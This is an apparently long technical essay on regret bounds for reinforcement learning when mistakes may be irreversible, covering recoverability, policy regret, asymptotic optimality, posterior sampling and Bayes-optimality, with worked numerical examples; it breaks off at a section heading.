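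The horizon must not grow too fast either. If it grew in proportion to t, the learner could keep spending a fixed share of its time on experiments, which would make regret linear. Geometric discounting satisfies the theorem's conditions on discounting, and a bandit is recoverable under it because a bad pull leaves nothing to repair before the next one. But geometric discounting is unsuitable for environments where repairs take time.

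Without recoverability, an agent that fully knows its environment may still fail to achieve vanishing regret. If it discounts future rewards, it can accept a permanent loss later in exchange for a small gain now, and its undiscounted regret then grows linearly. More learning would not help, because the failure comes from the agent's impatience.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a fixed communicating MDP, where every mistake can be repaired, regret can eventually grow like the logarithm of T. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) proves that if a learner's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every MDP of the class, then its regret in the MDP M is at least K(M)·log T to leading order. The constant K(M) measures the least regret a learner must incur to gather enough evidence to reject every alternative MDP that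 looks the same under optimal play but has different optimal policies. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives an algorithm that attains this constant in every communicating MDP, so the lower bound is tight to leading order over long horizons.

Progress at shorter horizons has been just as large. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, compare the bounds found since UCRL2. The best worst-case rate is now √(span·S·A·T) up to logarithmic factors, which no algorithm can improve. Only one earlier algorithm reached this rate efficiently without being given the span, and its guarantee held only for T above span¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰. With a span of 5, five states and two actions, that is about 10⁴¹ steps. Zamir and colleagues reduce the requirement to span²·S³·A, which is 6,250 steps for the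 same problem. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. They also prove that the part of the regret that dominates at short horizons must grow with the square of the span if the algorithm is not given the span, whereas linear growth is possible if it is.

Other work extends the theory to methods closer to practice. *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) gives a regret bound of order √T for a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters directly. The method does not need a simulator that can reset the environment. The bound requires every policy to settle into a single set of recurring states, which again excludes traps. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, study learners that must also keep a second quantity, such as a safety score, above a threshold on average. Both the regret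 and the total shortfall in the second quantity grow like T^(2/3). The learner may fall below the threshold while it learns as long as it meets the threshold on average, so safety failures of this kind are also repairable. Yu and colleagues still assume weak communication, and they leave open whether a central step of their argument holds without it.

Where these results drop the assumption, they rely on some other information instead. Zamir and colleagues state that sublinear regret without resets requires an assumption about structure. Wang and Si's remedy is to assume weak communication, and they consider it justified to neglect more general environments. Plaut and colleagues obtain sublinear regret in MDPs with traps, but their learner can ask a mentor for help.

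Chen (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State*, shows that a little ignorance is enough to bring the problem back. Chen considers a provider that serves a stream of requests with a limited budget, where each action also changes the state of the system. The provider knows exactly how its actions change the state and what reward they earn, but not how often each type of request will arrive, so it cannot tell which group of states it should settle in. Two request patterns can require different groups, and the provider may be unable to tell the patterns apart until it is too late to choose. Every policy then has linear regret under at least one of them. If the provider is told which group is right and how to get there with little loss, its regret is at most of order √T, given one further condition on how the system moves within that group.

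### When the assumption is false

The main objection to these algorithms is how they behave when the assumption fails. UCRL2 achieves low regret by treating anything unfamiliar as potentially excellent. For an action it has never tried, the margins of error are so wide that every reward and every next state is plausible, including a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. A forager who followed this rule would eat an unknown mushroom because it could be the best meal available, even though it could also be deadly.

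In the two-button example with a safe third action, waiting gives a reward of 0.9 per step, so always waiting incurs regret T/10 in either environment. UCRL2 waits only until it has enough data to establish that waiting yields less than 1 per step, and then it presses a button. In at least one of the two environments, it presses the wrong one with probability at least 1/2 and receives no reward afterwards. For long horizons its worst-case regret is therefore about T/2 or more, at least five times that of always waiting. UCRL2 does this badly because it readily tries uncertain actions, which makes it nearly optimal when every mistake can be repaired. The learner can't detect in time that a mistake will be irreversible, because surviving one action many times gives no evidence about an action it hasn't tried.

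Leike and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own approach, noting that a learner that must eventually act optimally has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure.

The best reply is that the assumption is the designer's responsibility, and the designer can often make it true. An engineer can let a program work on a copy of a database, limit the force of a robot's motors or train a controller in a simulator. Once every mistake the learner can make is repairable, caution loses more in the long run. The learner that sticks to the safe 0.9 loses T/10 over T steps, while UCRL2's loss per step goes to zero. The two-button proof shows that no learner can do well in both kinds of environment, so somebody has to choose which kind to design for, and an engineer who has inspected the system can choose better than the learner can. Researchers in this tradition are also open about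 the restriction. Bartlett and Tewari write that regret guarantees are impossible for MDPs in general, because the learner might get cut off from the best states.

I find this reply convincing for systems that someone has made repairable quickly enough to matter. A repair that takes ten years doesn't help a five-year project, even though the diameter is finite. The engineer also has to know which actions to block or back up before the learner starts. The learner lacked this same information in the two-button problem, and an action that nobody thought of remains as dangerous as before.

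## Scoring the learner only from the position it has reached

The second response changes the comparison instead of the environments. Regret, as defined so far, compares the learner with someone who has made the right choices since the first step. Theorists can instead compare the learner, at every step, with the best that anyone could do from its current position, taking earlier damage as given. Plaut and colleagues call this "defining regret relative to prior errors".

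The argument for scoring the learner this way is that no learner can meet a stricter standard in every environment at once. A guarantee that covers both two-button environments can't count the first press against the learner, because no learner gets that press right in both. But one learner can act well after that press in both environments. Something similar is possible in far larger classes, up to all computable environments, without assuming that mistakes are repairable.

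### Opponents who react

This kind of comparison is standard in *prediction with expert advice*. In each round a learner follows one of several experts, and an opponent sets the loss, between 0 and 1, that each recommendation brings. The simplest experts recommend the same action every time. Write f_t(x₁, …, x_t) for the loss in round t of a player whose actions so far are x₁ to x_t. If the learner plays X₁, X₂ and so on, its *external regret* over T rounds is

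External regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

In the second term, the expert who always recommends y takes over for one round at a time, and the opponent has always seen the learner's past moves instead of the expert's. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this situation could never arise, since the opponent would be reacting to one sequence of moves while the player secretly made another. They propose *policy regret*, which gives the expert its own past:

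Policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

This is the regret from the earlier sections, expressed in losses, except that each competitor can only repeat a single action. The two measures agree if the losses do not depend on earlier moves, just as tomorrow's weather does not depend on today's forecast.

They can disagree completely when the opponent reacts. Suppose a learner and an opponent play 1,000 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. The opponent cooperates until the learner first defects, then defects in every later round. The table shows how two simple learners score against the experts "always cooperate" and "always defect".

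| Learner | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |
| Always cooperates | 600 | 400 | 0 |

The defector earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 999, for a total of about 201. It has no external regret because cooperating against the moves the opponent actually made would have earned even less. The cooperator earns 600 but has an external regret of 400, because defecting against 1,000 cooperative moves would have earned 1,000. This opponent would not have kept cooperating after a defection, so external regret ranks the defector above the cooperator even though the defector earns less.

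*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) describes an extreme case with one expert who always prays and one who always curses. A single curse sends the learner to hell permanently. If we score the experts on the game as it actually went, the praying expert goes to hell too, so the learner has no regret.

Policy regret includes the loss from that first mistake, so the impossibility result returns. Arora and colleagues prove that every learner has policy regret that grows linearly against some opponent. Let y be the learner's most likely first action and p its probability. The opponent assigns no loss in the first round. In every later round it assigns a loss of 1 if the learner began with y and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner has done since. The learner's expected loss is p(T−1), while an expert who always plays some other action loses nothing. With two actions,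 p is at least 1/2, so the policy regret is at least (T−1)/2, the same bound as for Kosoy's pair of environments. The learner's external regret against this opponent is zero.

### Opponents who forget

Arora and colleagues obtain sublinear policy regret against an opponent with bounded memory, whose losses depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. The learner runs an ordinary bandit algorithm in blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. It plays one action throughout each block and reports only the block's average loss to the algorithm. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers nothing except that action, so it treats the learner exactly like an expert who has always played it. If the algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the learner's policy regret is at most

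τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The middle term covers the rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. For EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm with R(J) = √(7Jk·ln k) for k actions, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

Tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, has a memory of one round. In a game of a million rounds with two actions, blocks of 47 rounds keep the learner's policy regret below about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that bounded-memory opponents can force regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even on a learner that sees the loss every action would have brought. The unforgiving opponent in the table has a memory as long as the game, so the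 result does not cover it. Arora and colleagues point out that assuming bounded memory serves the same purpose as assuming that the learner can recover quickly from its mistakes.

De Farias and Megiddo had used a similar condition in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Their algorithm follows each expert for longer and longer stretches and records only the reward it earns while doing so, which lets it learn that cooperation increases its reward. In the long run it does as well as the best expert if the opponent is *flexible*, meaning that the average reward from following an expert settles at the same level whatever happened before.

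In their example of an inflexible opponent, the game is matching pennies, and the player wins 1 when the two coins differ and loses 1 when they match. The opponent has a secret string of ten heads and tails, and it plays at random for the first ten rounds. If the player's first ten moves reproduce the string, the opponent plays tails forever, and the player can win every round with heads. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random. There are 1,024 possible strings, so for at least one of them the learner's chance of reproducing it is at most 1 in 1,024. A learner that fails to reproduce the string suffers no visible harm but permanently loses its chance of steady winnings, so this is a trap in the sense defined earlier.

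In games with changing states, a bound on the opponent's memory is no longer enough for low policy regret. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that low policy regret can be impractical to achieve even against an opponent with no memory of the learner's earlier policies. This can happen if the opponent's way of responding changes over time or the learner has exponentially many policies to choose from. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the opponent has bounded memory and a fixed response rule.

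### Episodes with and without resets

Much of reinforcement learning theory divides time into K episodes of H steps each. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret over these episodes as

Regret = Σ over k of [V*(x_k) − V^{π_k}(x_k)]

Here x_k is the state in which episode k starts, π_k is the learner's policy in that episode, and the two values are the expected rewards over H steps of the optimal policy and of π_k. The formula takes x_k as given. This is harmless if a reset returns the learner to the same start each time, because the learner's actions can't affect x_k. But if each episode starts where the last one ended, the formula leaves out all earlier damage each time a new episode begins, which is every H steps.

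Suppose a learner plays 100 episodes of 100 steps and presses the wrong button on its first step. If the environment resets after each episode, the learner presses the right button from the second episode onwards, so it earns 9,900 and its regret is 100. If the environment never resets, the learner earns nothing in all 10,000 steps, but its regret is still 100, because in every later episode the best policy from the position it has reached also earns nothing.

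He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, study a single run without episodes. They sum the gap in discounted value, V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t), over the states s_t that the learner visits. When the number of steps T is large, their optimistic algorithm keeps this sum to order √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, in every MDP with S states and A actions. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

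The theorem does not assume a limit on the diameter, so it covers MDPs with traps. With γ = 0.99, a wrong first press adds 100 to the sum, and every later step adds zero. He and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may get stuck in bad states within its first few steps, so their guarantee does not ensure that it learns a good policy. They consider this a fundamental limitation of learning online without restarts.

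Scoring the learner from its current position is fair when it did not choose that position. In *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023), an adversary may pick the starting state, so the learner is not to blame for a bad one. But the same formula also leaves out the loss a learner causes by moving itself into a bad state.

### Asymptotic optimality

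Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, extend the idea to environments that may depend on the whole history. As in the definition of recoverability, V*(h) is the best value still attainable after history h, and V^π(h) is the value of the learner's own policy on the same scale. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class if, in every environment of the class,

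V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, where h_t is the history that the learner itself has produced by step t. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps over the first t steps goes to zero. A weakly optimal learner may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

A learner that has pressed the wrong button meets both standards, because V* and V^π are both 0 from the second step onwards and the gap between them is zero. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on. They say this problem seems unavoidable when some states can become unreachable.

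This standard can favor the worse learner, as the earlier example with the safe action shows. When waiting pays 0.9 per step, a learner that always waits has a value of 0.9, but someone who knew the right button could press it now and get 1. The gap is 0.1 at every step, so the learner is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. A learner that tosses a coin and immediately presses a button is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments. Yet the waiting learner has only a fifth of the coin-tossing learner's worst-case regret, so the claim that nobody can ask for more than this standard is wrong here.

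In other respects the standard is very demanding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under any computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. In their proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none, so a strongly optimal learner must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". A second environment is identical up to that time, but after it a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The learner never plays such a run, so it keeps getting 1/2. A computable deterministic learner fails even the weak standard, because some computable environment simulates the learner's program and rewards only the actions the program does not choose.

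A learner can have sublinear regret without being strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues consider a bandit with arms that give rewards of 0 and 1, and a learner that pulls the worse arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows logarithmically with time, but at each of those steps its value is at least 1−γ below the optimum.

Randomised exploration overcomes the obstacle that deterministic policies face. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, construct an agent called Inq. As long as its effective horizon stays bounded, Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance events. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from exploring about which environment it is in.

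### Why Thompson sampling works in any countable class

Thompson sampling, which began in 1933 as a method for bandits, achieves a version of asymptotic optimality more simply. Leike and colleagues start from a countable class of environments and a prior that gives each of them positive probability. The learner repeats three steps:

1. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
2. Draw one environment at random according to these probabilities.
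3. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.

They prove that the expected gap between V* and V^π goes to zero in every environment of the class, a property they call asymptotic optimality *in mean*. Serious mistakes can recur indefinitely, but the probability of making one at step t goes to zero as t grows.

The proof relies on the fact that, with probability one, the probability of the true environment μ does not go to zero. The learner therefore keeps drawing μ, along with any other environment whose probability does not go to zero, and keeps following the optimal policy for each. If one of these environments wrongly predicted what happens under any of these policies, the observations would lower its probability.

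Late in the run, then, when the learner draws an environment ρ, the optimal policy for the true environment μ and the optimal policy for ρ almost certainly each have nearly the same value in both environments. In ρ, the policy optimal for ρ is worth at least as much as the policy optimal for μ. Following the policy optimal for ρ in the true environment therefore loses almost nothing, even if ρ is badly wrong about actions that neither policy takes.

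In the two-button problem with equal prior probabilities, drawing an environment amounts to choosing the button by coin toss. After the press, the learner knows which environment it is in and acts optimally from then on, so the theorem holds even though regret is linear.

Leike and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In their example, a detour might become worthwhile at any time, so the learner has to test it infinitely often, and it loses the same amount of reward with each test.

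### Why an optimal learner must try everything

In the two-button problem, the learner has to choose before it knows anything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even a learner with time to gather experience generally cannot both avoid disasters and become optimal.

The theorem assumes that the learner is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and that its value in the true environment never approaches 1, the maximum (the "No Heaven" assumption). Then, for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the learner keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a particular course of action, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability.

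The proof first shows that a strongly optimal learner must try everything. Suppose a forager keeps coming across white mushrooms but eats only nine in its whole life. Another computable environment matches the true one until the forager eats a tenth, after which every reward is the maximum. The forager never eats the tenth, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, though, it keeps passing up a value of 1 while its own value stays clearly below 1. This gap does not go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. The same argument works for any other finite number of mushrooms, and for any computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

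If each white mushroom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being deadly, a forager survives eating 1,000 of them with probability 37 per cent and 10,000 with probability 0.005 per cent. A strongly optimal forager eats infinitely many unless one kills it, so its probability of surviving forever is zero. Spacing these meals further and further apart only postpones its death.

The title of the paper comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent is destroyed". Cohen and colleagues leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. It could mean that all future rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent *incapacitated*. They argue that a person or an autopilot that can no longer destroy itself has lost most of its ordinary abilities, since even a pen gives a person the means.

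"Incapacitated" may be too strong for some of the cases it covers. If an engineer puts a fence along a cliff, the agent can no longer fall off, but it has lost little. Cohen and colleagues exempt a chess program, because it never had any way to destroy itself. The theorem allows such harmless outcomes, but someone other than the learner has to bring them about, because the learner keeps testing any danger it can still reach.

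The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal learners because it requires the dangerous situation to make up a lasting share of the learner's time. If that situation recurs ever more rarely, a weakly optimal learner can avoid the danger forever.

### Where the assumptions matter

The No Heaven assumption is needed because a learner that already receives nearly the maximum reward forever has nothing better to look for. In the two-button problem, for example, a learner that has pressed the right button can stop exploring. The assumption allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often, as long as it does not fill nearly all of the learner's effective horizon. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, Inq and a third agent called BayesExp try everything even when the assumption fails.

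The theorem also depends on how large the class of environments is. The argument about the tenth mushroom works only if the learner has to perform well in the environment where that mushroom brings permanent bliss. If the designer excludes such environments, the learner can avoid the mushrooms and still be optimal in every remaining environment. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing something enormous, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal learner would have to find out.

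Cohen and colleagues also tested the three agents in simulation, on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever, while a dispenser gave 1 point three times out of four. Over 20 runs, all three agents explored until they fell into traps. The researchers' own agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor, avoided them. Because the experiment used approximate versions of the agents in a world deliberately filled with traps, it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how common such worlds are.

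The theorem does not apply to Hutter's AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It may stop exploring when, by its estimate, the likely gain no longer justifies the reward given up. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian learner that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The learner's prior assigns probability 1/2 to 0 forever and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with less for later ones.

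With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If the learner tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try has an expected value of at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, so the learner never tries again. If the second action does start giving rewards at step 200, the learner loses half the attainable reward from then on. It accepts this small risk because it weighs each environment by its probability, whereas an asymptotically optimal learner has to succeed in all of them.

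## Averaging performance over a prior

The third response to the two-button proof is to require good performance on average rather than success in every environment. The designer assigns each environment μ a prior probability w(μ), and the learner tries to maximize its expected reward when the true environment is drawn from that distribution.

The argument for averaging over a prior is that an agent has to act on what it believes. Suppose a learner with a horizon of 10,000 steps has good reason to think button A is right with probability 0.95. Choosing by a fair coin toss minimises its worst-case regret but ignores this belief, and earns an expected 5,000 in either environment. Pressing A earns 10,000 with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise, an average of 9,500. Few people who held that belief and cared about the outcome would toss the coin.

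A best policy under a prior always exists, with or without traps. The prior turns the class into one large environment, in which chance first picks μ with probability w(μ) and μ then runs. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some policy is optimal in such a mixture of computable environments if rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and observations. This policy, called Bayes-optimal, explores whenever the prior and the observations so far make exploring worthwhile.

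### Bayesian regret and Bayes-optimality

It is easy to confuse two standards here. *Bayesian regret* averages the ordinary regret over the prior:

Bayesian regret_T(π) = Σ over μ of w(μ) · Regret_T(π, μ)

It compares the learner with someone who knows the environment. *Bayes-optimality* compares the learner with other learners who do not. If we average all rewards over the prior, Bayesian regret splits into two parts:

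Bayesian regret of π = (informed reward − Bayes-optimal reward) + (Bayes-optimal reward − reward of π)

The first bracket is the regret due to not knowing the environment, which no learner can avoid. Only the second depends on π, and it is zero for the Bayes-optimal policy. That policy therefore has the lowest possible Bayesian regret, but this minimum may still be large.

In the example, the informed optimal policy earns 10,000 in both environments, and the Bayes-optimal policy, which presses A, earns 9,500 on average. Its Bayesian regret is therefore 500, which is 0.05T for a general horizon T. Averaging over a prior makes the regret smaller than T/2, but the regret still grows in proportion to T.

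Bayesian regret also depends on how the designer describes the uncertainty. A learner that presses A has no regret if a loaded coin inside a single environment picks the good button, but its Bayesian regret is 500 if the same odds describe two environments. Pressing A is Bayes-optimal in both cases and has the same chance of success. Bayes-optimality is therefore the better guide to what a learner should do, while Bayesian regret measures what it would gain from knowing more.

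### Posterior sampling when mistakes can be repaired

Most results on Bayesian regret concern posterior sampling (the Thompson sampling described above), in which the learner draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Russo and Van Roy (2013) proved one of the first regret bounds for a reinforcement learning method that does not rely on optimism. Their bound on Bayesian regret after T steps is of order H·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

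The proof uses the fact that, given everything the learner has seen, the environment it draws has the same probability distribution as the true one. The best attainable reward is therefore the same on average in both, and the learner's expected regret equals the average difference between what its policy would earn in the drawn environment and what it earns in the true one. This difference is a prediction error about actions the learner is taking, so the learner collects the data that correct it, and the error shrinks from episode to episode.

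*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) shows that when the environment restarts each episode, the main term of unmodified posterior sampling's Bayesian regret over K episodes is of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this order for every prior. The bound holds for any prior, whereas earlier bounds of comparable sharpness required the prior to treat different parts of the environment as independent.

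The restarts limit the damage from traps. In the earlier two-button example with restarts every 100 steps, a wrong first press adds only 100 to the regret. With the prior of 0.95 and 0.05, posterior sampling presses the wrong button in the first episode with probability 0.095, so its Bayesian regret is 9.5 however many episodes follow.

Without restarts, theorists again assume that mistakes can be repaired. Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, study a version called TSDE. It draws a new environment when the current episode has lasted one step longer than the previous one, or sooner if the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled. They require every MDP that the prior allows to be weakly communicating, with a bias span of at most B. Bayesian regret is then at most

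(B+1)·√(2SAT·log T) + 49·B·S·√(AT·log(AT))

With five states, two actions and B = 5, this guarantees an average loss of at most 0.26 per step over a billion steps and 0.028 over 100 billion. These figures are close to those for UCRL2 with a diameter of 5.

In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) use chance instead of counts to decide when the learner draws a new environment. The probability at each step is √(SA/T), which for the same small problem means a new draw about once every 32 steps when T is 10,000 and once every 316 steps when T is a million. This simpler rule suits problems too large for keeping counts, and the bound is of similar order. They too assume weak communication, and describe weakly communicating MDPs as the most general class for which finite-time regret bounds are plausible.

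The limit B on the span can fail even without traps. Fruit and colleagues give an example with two states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 1, and only one action in each. The learner switches between them with an unknown probability θ, and the span is 1/(2θ). If the prior puts some probability on every interval of θ near zero, as common continuous priors do, no finite B covers all the possibilities and the theorem no longer applies. A designer who wants the guarantee must build a limit on repair times into the prior.

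Even a valid bound on the average leaves room for poor performance in particular environments, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. An environment with prior probability 0.001 adds at most T/1,000 to the Bayesian regret even if the learner earns nothing there. (How much a bound on the average implies for each environment depends on that environment's prior probability.)

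### Posterior sampling with traps

In the two-button problem without restarts, posterior sampling draws μ_A with probability 0.95 and presses A. With probability 0.05, it draws the unlikely hypothesis μ_B and presses B.

| Learner, T = 10,000 | Reward in μ_A | Reward in μ_B | Average under the prior | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses A (Bayes-optimal) | 10,000 | 0 | 9,500 | 500 |
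| Posterior sampling | 9,500 | 500 | 9,050 | 950 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The Bayesian regret is 2·0.95·0.05·T = 950, because the learner errs when it draws one environment and the other is true. The first step of the proof above still holds, but the second fails. The learner discovers its prediction error immediately after the press, too late to use what it has learned.

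With a single choice between two buttons, posterior sampling has at most twice the Bayesian regret of the best policy. It can do far worse when the learner faces the same risky choice repeatedly. Suppose a learner can wait for a reward of 0.9 per step or press a single button. Under its prior, the button leads to a reward of 1 per step forever with probability 0.05 and 0 per step forever with probability 0.95. The Bayes-optimal policy always waits. Over 10,000 steps it earns 9,000, and its Bayesian regret is 50, because with probability 0.05 pressing the button at the start would have earned 1,000 more.

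A learner using posterior sampling presses the button as soon as it draws the favourable hypothesis. It learns nothing about the button by waiting, so the probability of drawing that hypothesis stays at 0.05. On TSDE's schedule, it presses after about 380 steps on average and almost certainly before step 10,000. Its expected reward is about 820 and its Bayesian regret is about 8,230, more than 160 times that of waiting. Ouyang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because the learner cannot return to its earlier state after pressing the button.

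In a 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, argued over a problem of this kind. Kosoy had defended posterior sampling against the charge that it is pure trial and error, because the learner does not have to try something its beliefs already rule out as a bad idea. Taylor asked about an agent that gave a 5 per cent chance to a world in which nuclear war is good, for instance because it eliminates other destructive technologies for a long time. The agent would start a nuclear war with probability 5 per cent in each learning period. If nothing changed its beliefs, the chance of war within ten periods would be about 40 per cent.

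Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or at least assign it a much lower probability, because its initial policy would mostly reflect the more likely anti-war hypothesis and so would lose value faster if the pro-war hypothesis were true. The agent would then keep the anti-war hypothesis and not start a war. She suggested this might be formalised as a search for a fixed point where the prior and the policy fit each other.

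This reply describes a different algorithm from ordinary posterior sampling, which has no step that discards a hypothesis because acting on the others would cause a large loss if that hypothesis were true. Taylor's objection to posterior sampling therefore stands. It does not apply in the same way to a Bayes-optimal agent, which would weigh both hypotheses before acting. If that agent gave 5 per cent credence to the hypothesis that favours war, it would start one only if the possible gain were more than 19 times the possible loss. Taylor preferred an agent with a fixed, well-chosen prior, closer to AIXI, to one with guarantees over a broad class of environments.

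### The difficulty of computing the best policy

The Bayes-optimal policy avoids these mistakes but is hard to compute, because the learner has to plan for everything it might come to believe as well as everything the environment might do. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion possible histories of 20 steps.

Without traps, posterior sampling can be an easier way to approach Bayes-optimal performance. If its Bayesian regret per step goes to zero, so does its per-step shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy, because that shortfall is one of the two parts of Bayesian regret. When the prior is an explicit list of small MDPs, the learner only has to solve one of them for each draw.

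In 2018 Kosoy asked whether any efficient algorithm could come similarly close when there are traps, and wrote that neither answer would surprise her much. The reply she received more or less settled the question by showing that the problem is NP-hard even if every environment is deterministic. An efficient algorithm for it would also give us efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them.

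To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose a learner walks past 50 switches, turns each one on or off, and can never go back. Every possible environment has a list of three settings, such as switch 4 on, switch 17 off and switch 32 on. As soon as the learner makes one of these settings, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. If it passes the last switch without making any of them, it receives 0 forever.

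Someone who knows the environment only has to set one switch correctly. A learner that considers all the environments equally likely has to find the combination that satisfies the most lists, which is the MAX-3SAT problem. A random combination satisfies 7/8 of the lists on average. Finding one that beats 7/8 by any fixed margin is NP-hard, even when some combination satisfies all of them. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within 0.12 per step of the Bayes-optimal reward over a long horizon. If the learner could walk past the switches again after a failure, posterior sampling would do well, because each failed walk would rule out at least the environment the learner had sampled.

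Bayesians can answer that a standard can be valid even if nobody can compute it. Perfect play in chess determines which moves are mistakes, although nobody can compute perfect play. Kosoy accepts Bayes-optimality as the natural target when there are traps, and considers how to find good approximations the central question. As a rule of thumb, she proposes being optimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved at little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty that can be resolved only at great loss. A learner following this rule would try an unfamiliar arm of a bandit but leave the button in the waiting example alone. The Bayesians' answer works for Bayes-optimality as a definition of good behaviour, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for any machine that someone could build. Kosoy notes that even checking whether a given prior allows Bayesian regret per step to vanish is NP-hard.

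### Bayesian paranoia

A Bayes-optimal agent may also be so cautious that it never learns. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by staying put. It believes that a new action would bring 0.6 per step forever with probability 0.8 and 0 forever with probability 0.2. The new action has an expected reward of 0.8·0.6 = 0.48 per step, so the agent stays put. It observes nothing about the new action, so its belief remains at 0.8 and it makes the same decision at every later step.

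If the new action is good, which is likely under the learner's prior, the learner loses 0.1 per step by not trying it, or 1,000 over 10,000 steps. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the possible gain and the possible loss both grow with it. The learner tries the new action only if its prior gives the action more than an 83 per cent probability of being good. If a bad outcome lasted only one step, a probability of 0.05 per cent would be enough over the same 10,000 steps, because the learner would be risking 0.5 for a chance to gain 1,000.

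Kosoy calls this *Bayesian paranoia*. In her example, an agent finds it plausible that raising its left arm will send it to hell. The hypothesis is simple, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses gives it noticeable weight. The agent never raises the arm, so it never finds out that the hypothesis is false.

A Bayesian would reply that staying put is correct if the learner's beliefs are correct. If 100 learners face environments that follow the stated odds and all of them stay put, they earn 500,000 in total over 10,000 steps. If they all try the new action, about 80 do better and about 20 earn nothing, and the total is about 480,000. A rule that made learners bolder would therefore lower their average earnings.

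This seems right for the numerical example, where the odds are given. It does not help with the left arm, where the fear comes only from the prior's weights and not from evidence. An observer can call the fear unreasonable, but the agent cannot safely test it. How well the agent does then depends on choosing a good prior before it starts.

### Dogmatic priors

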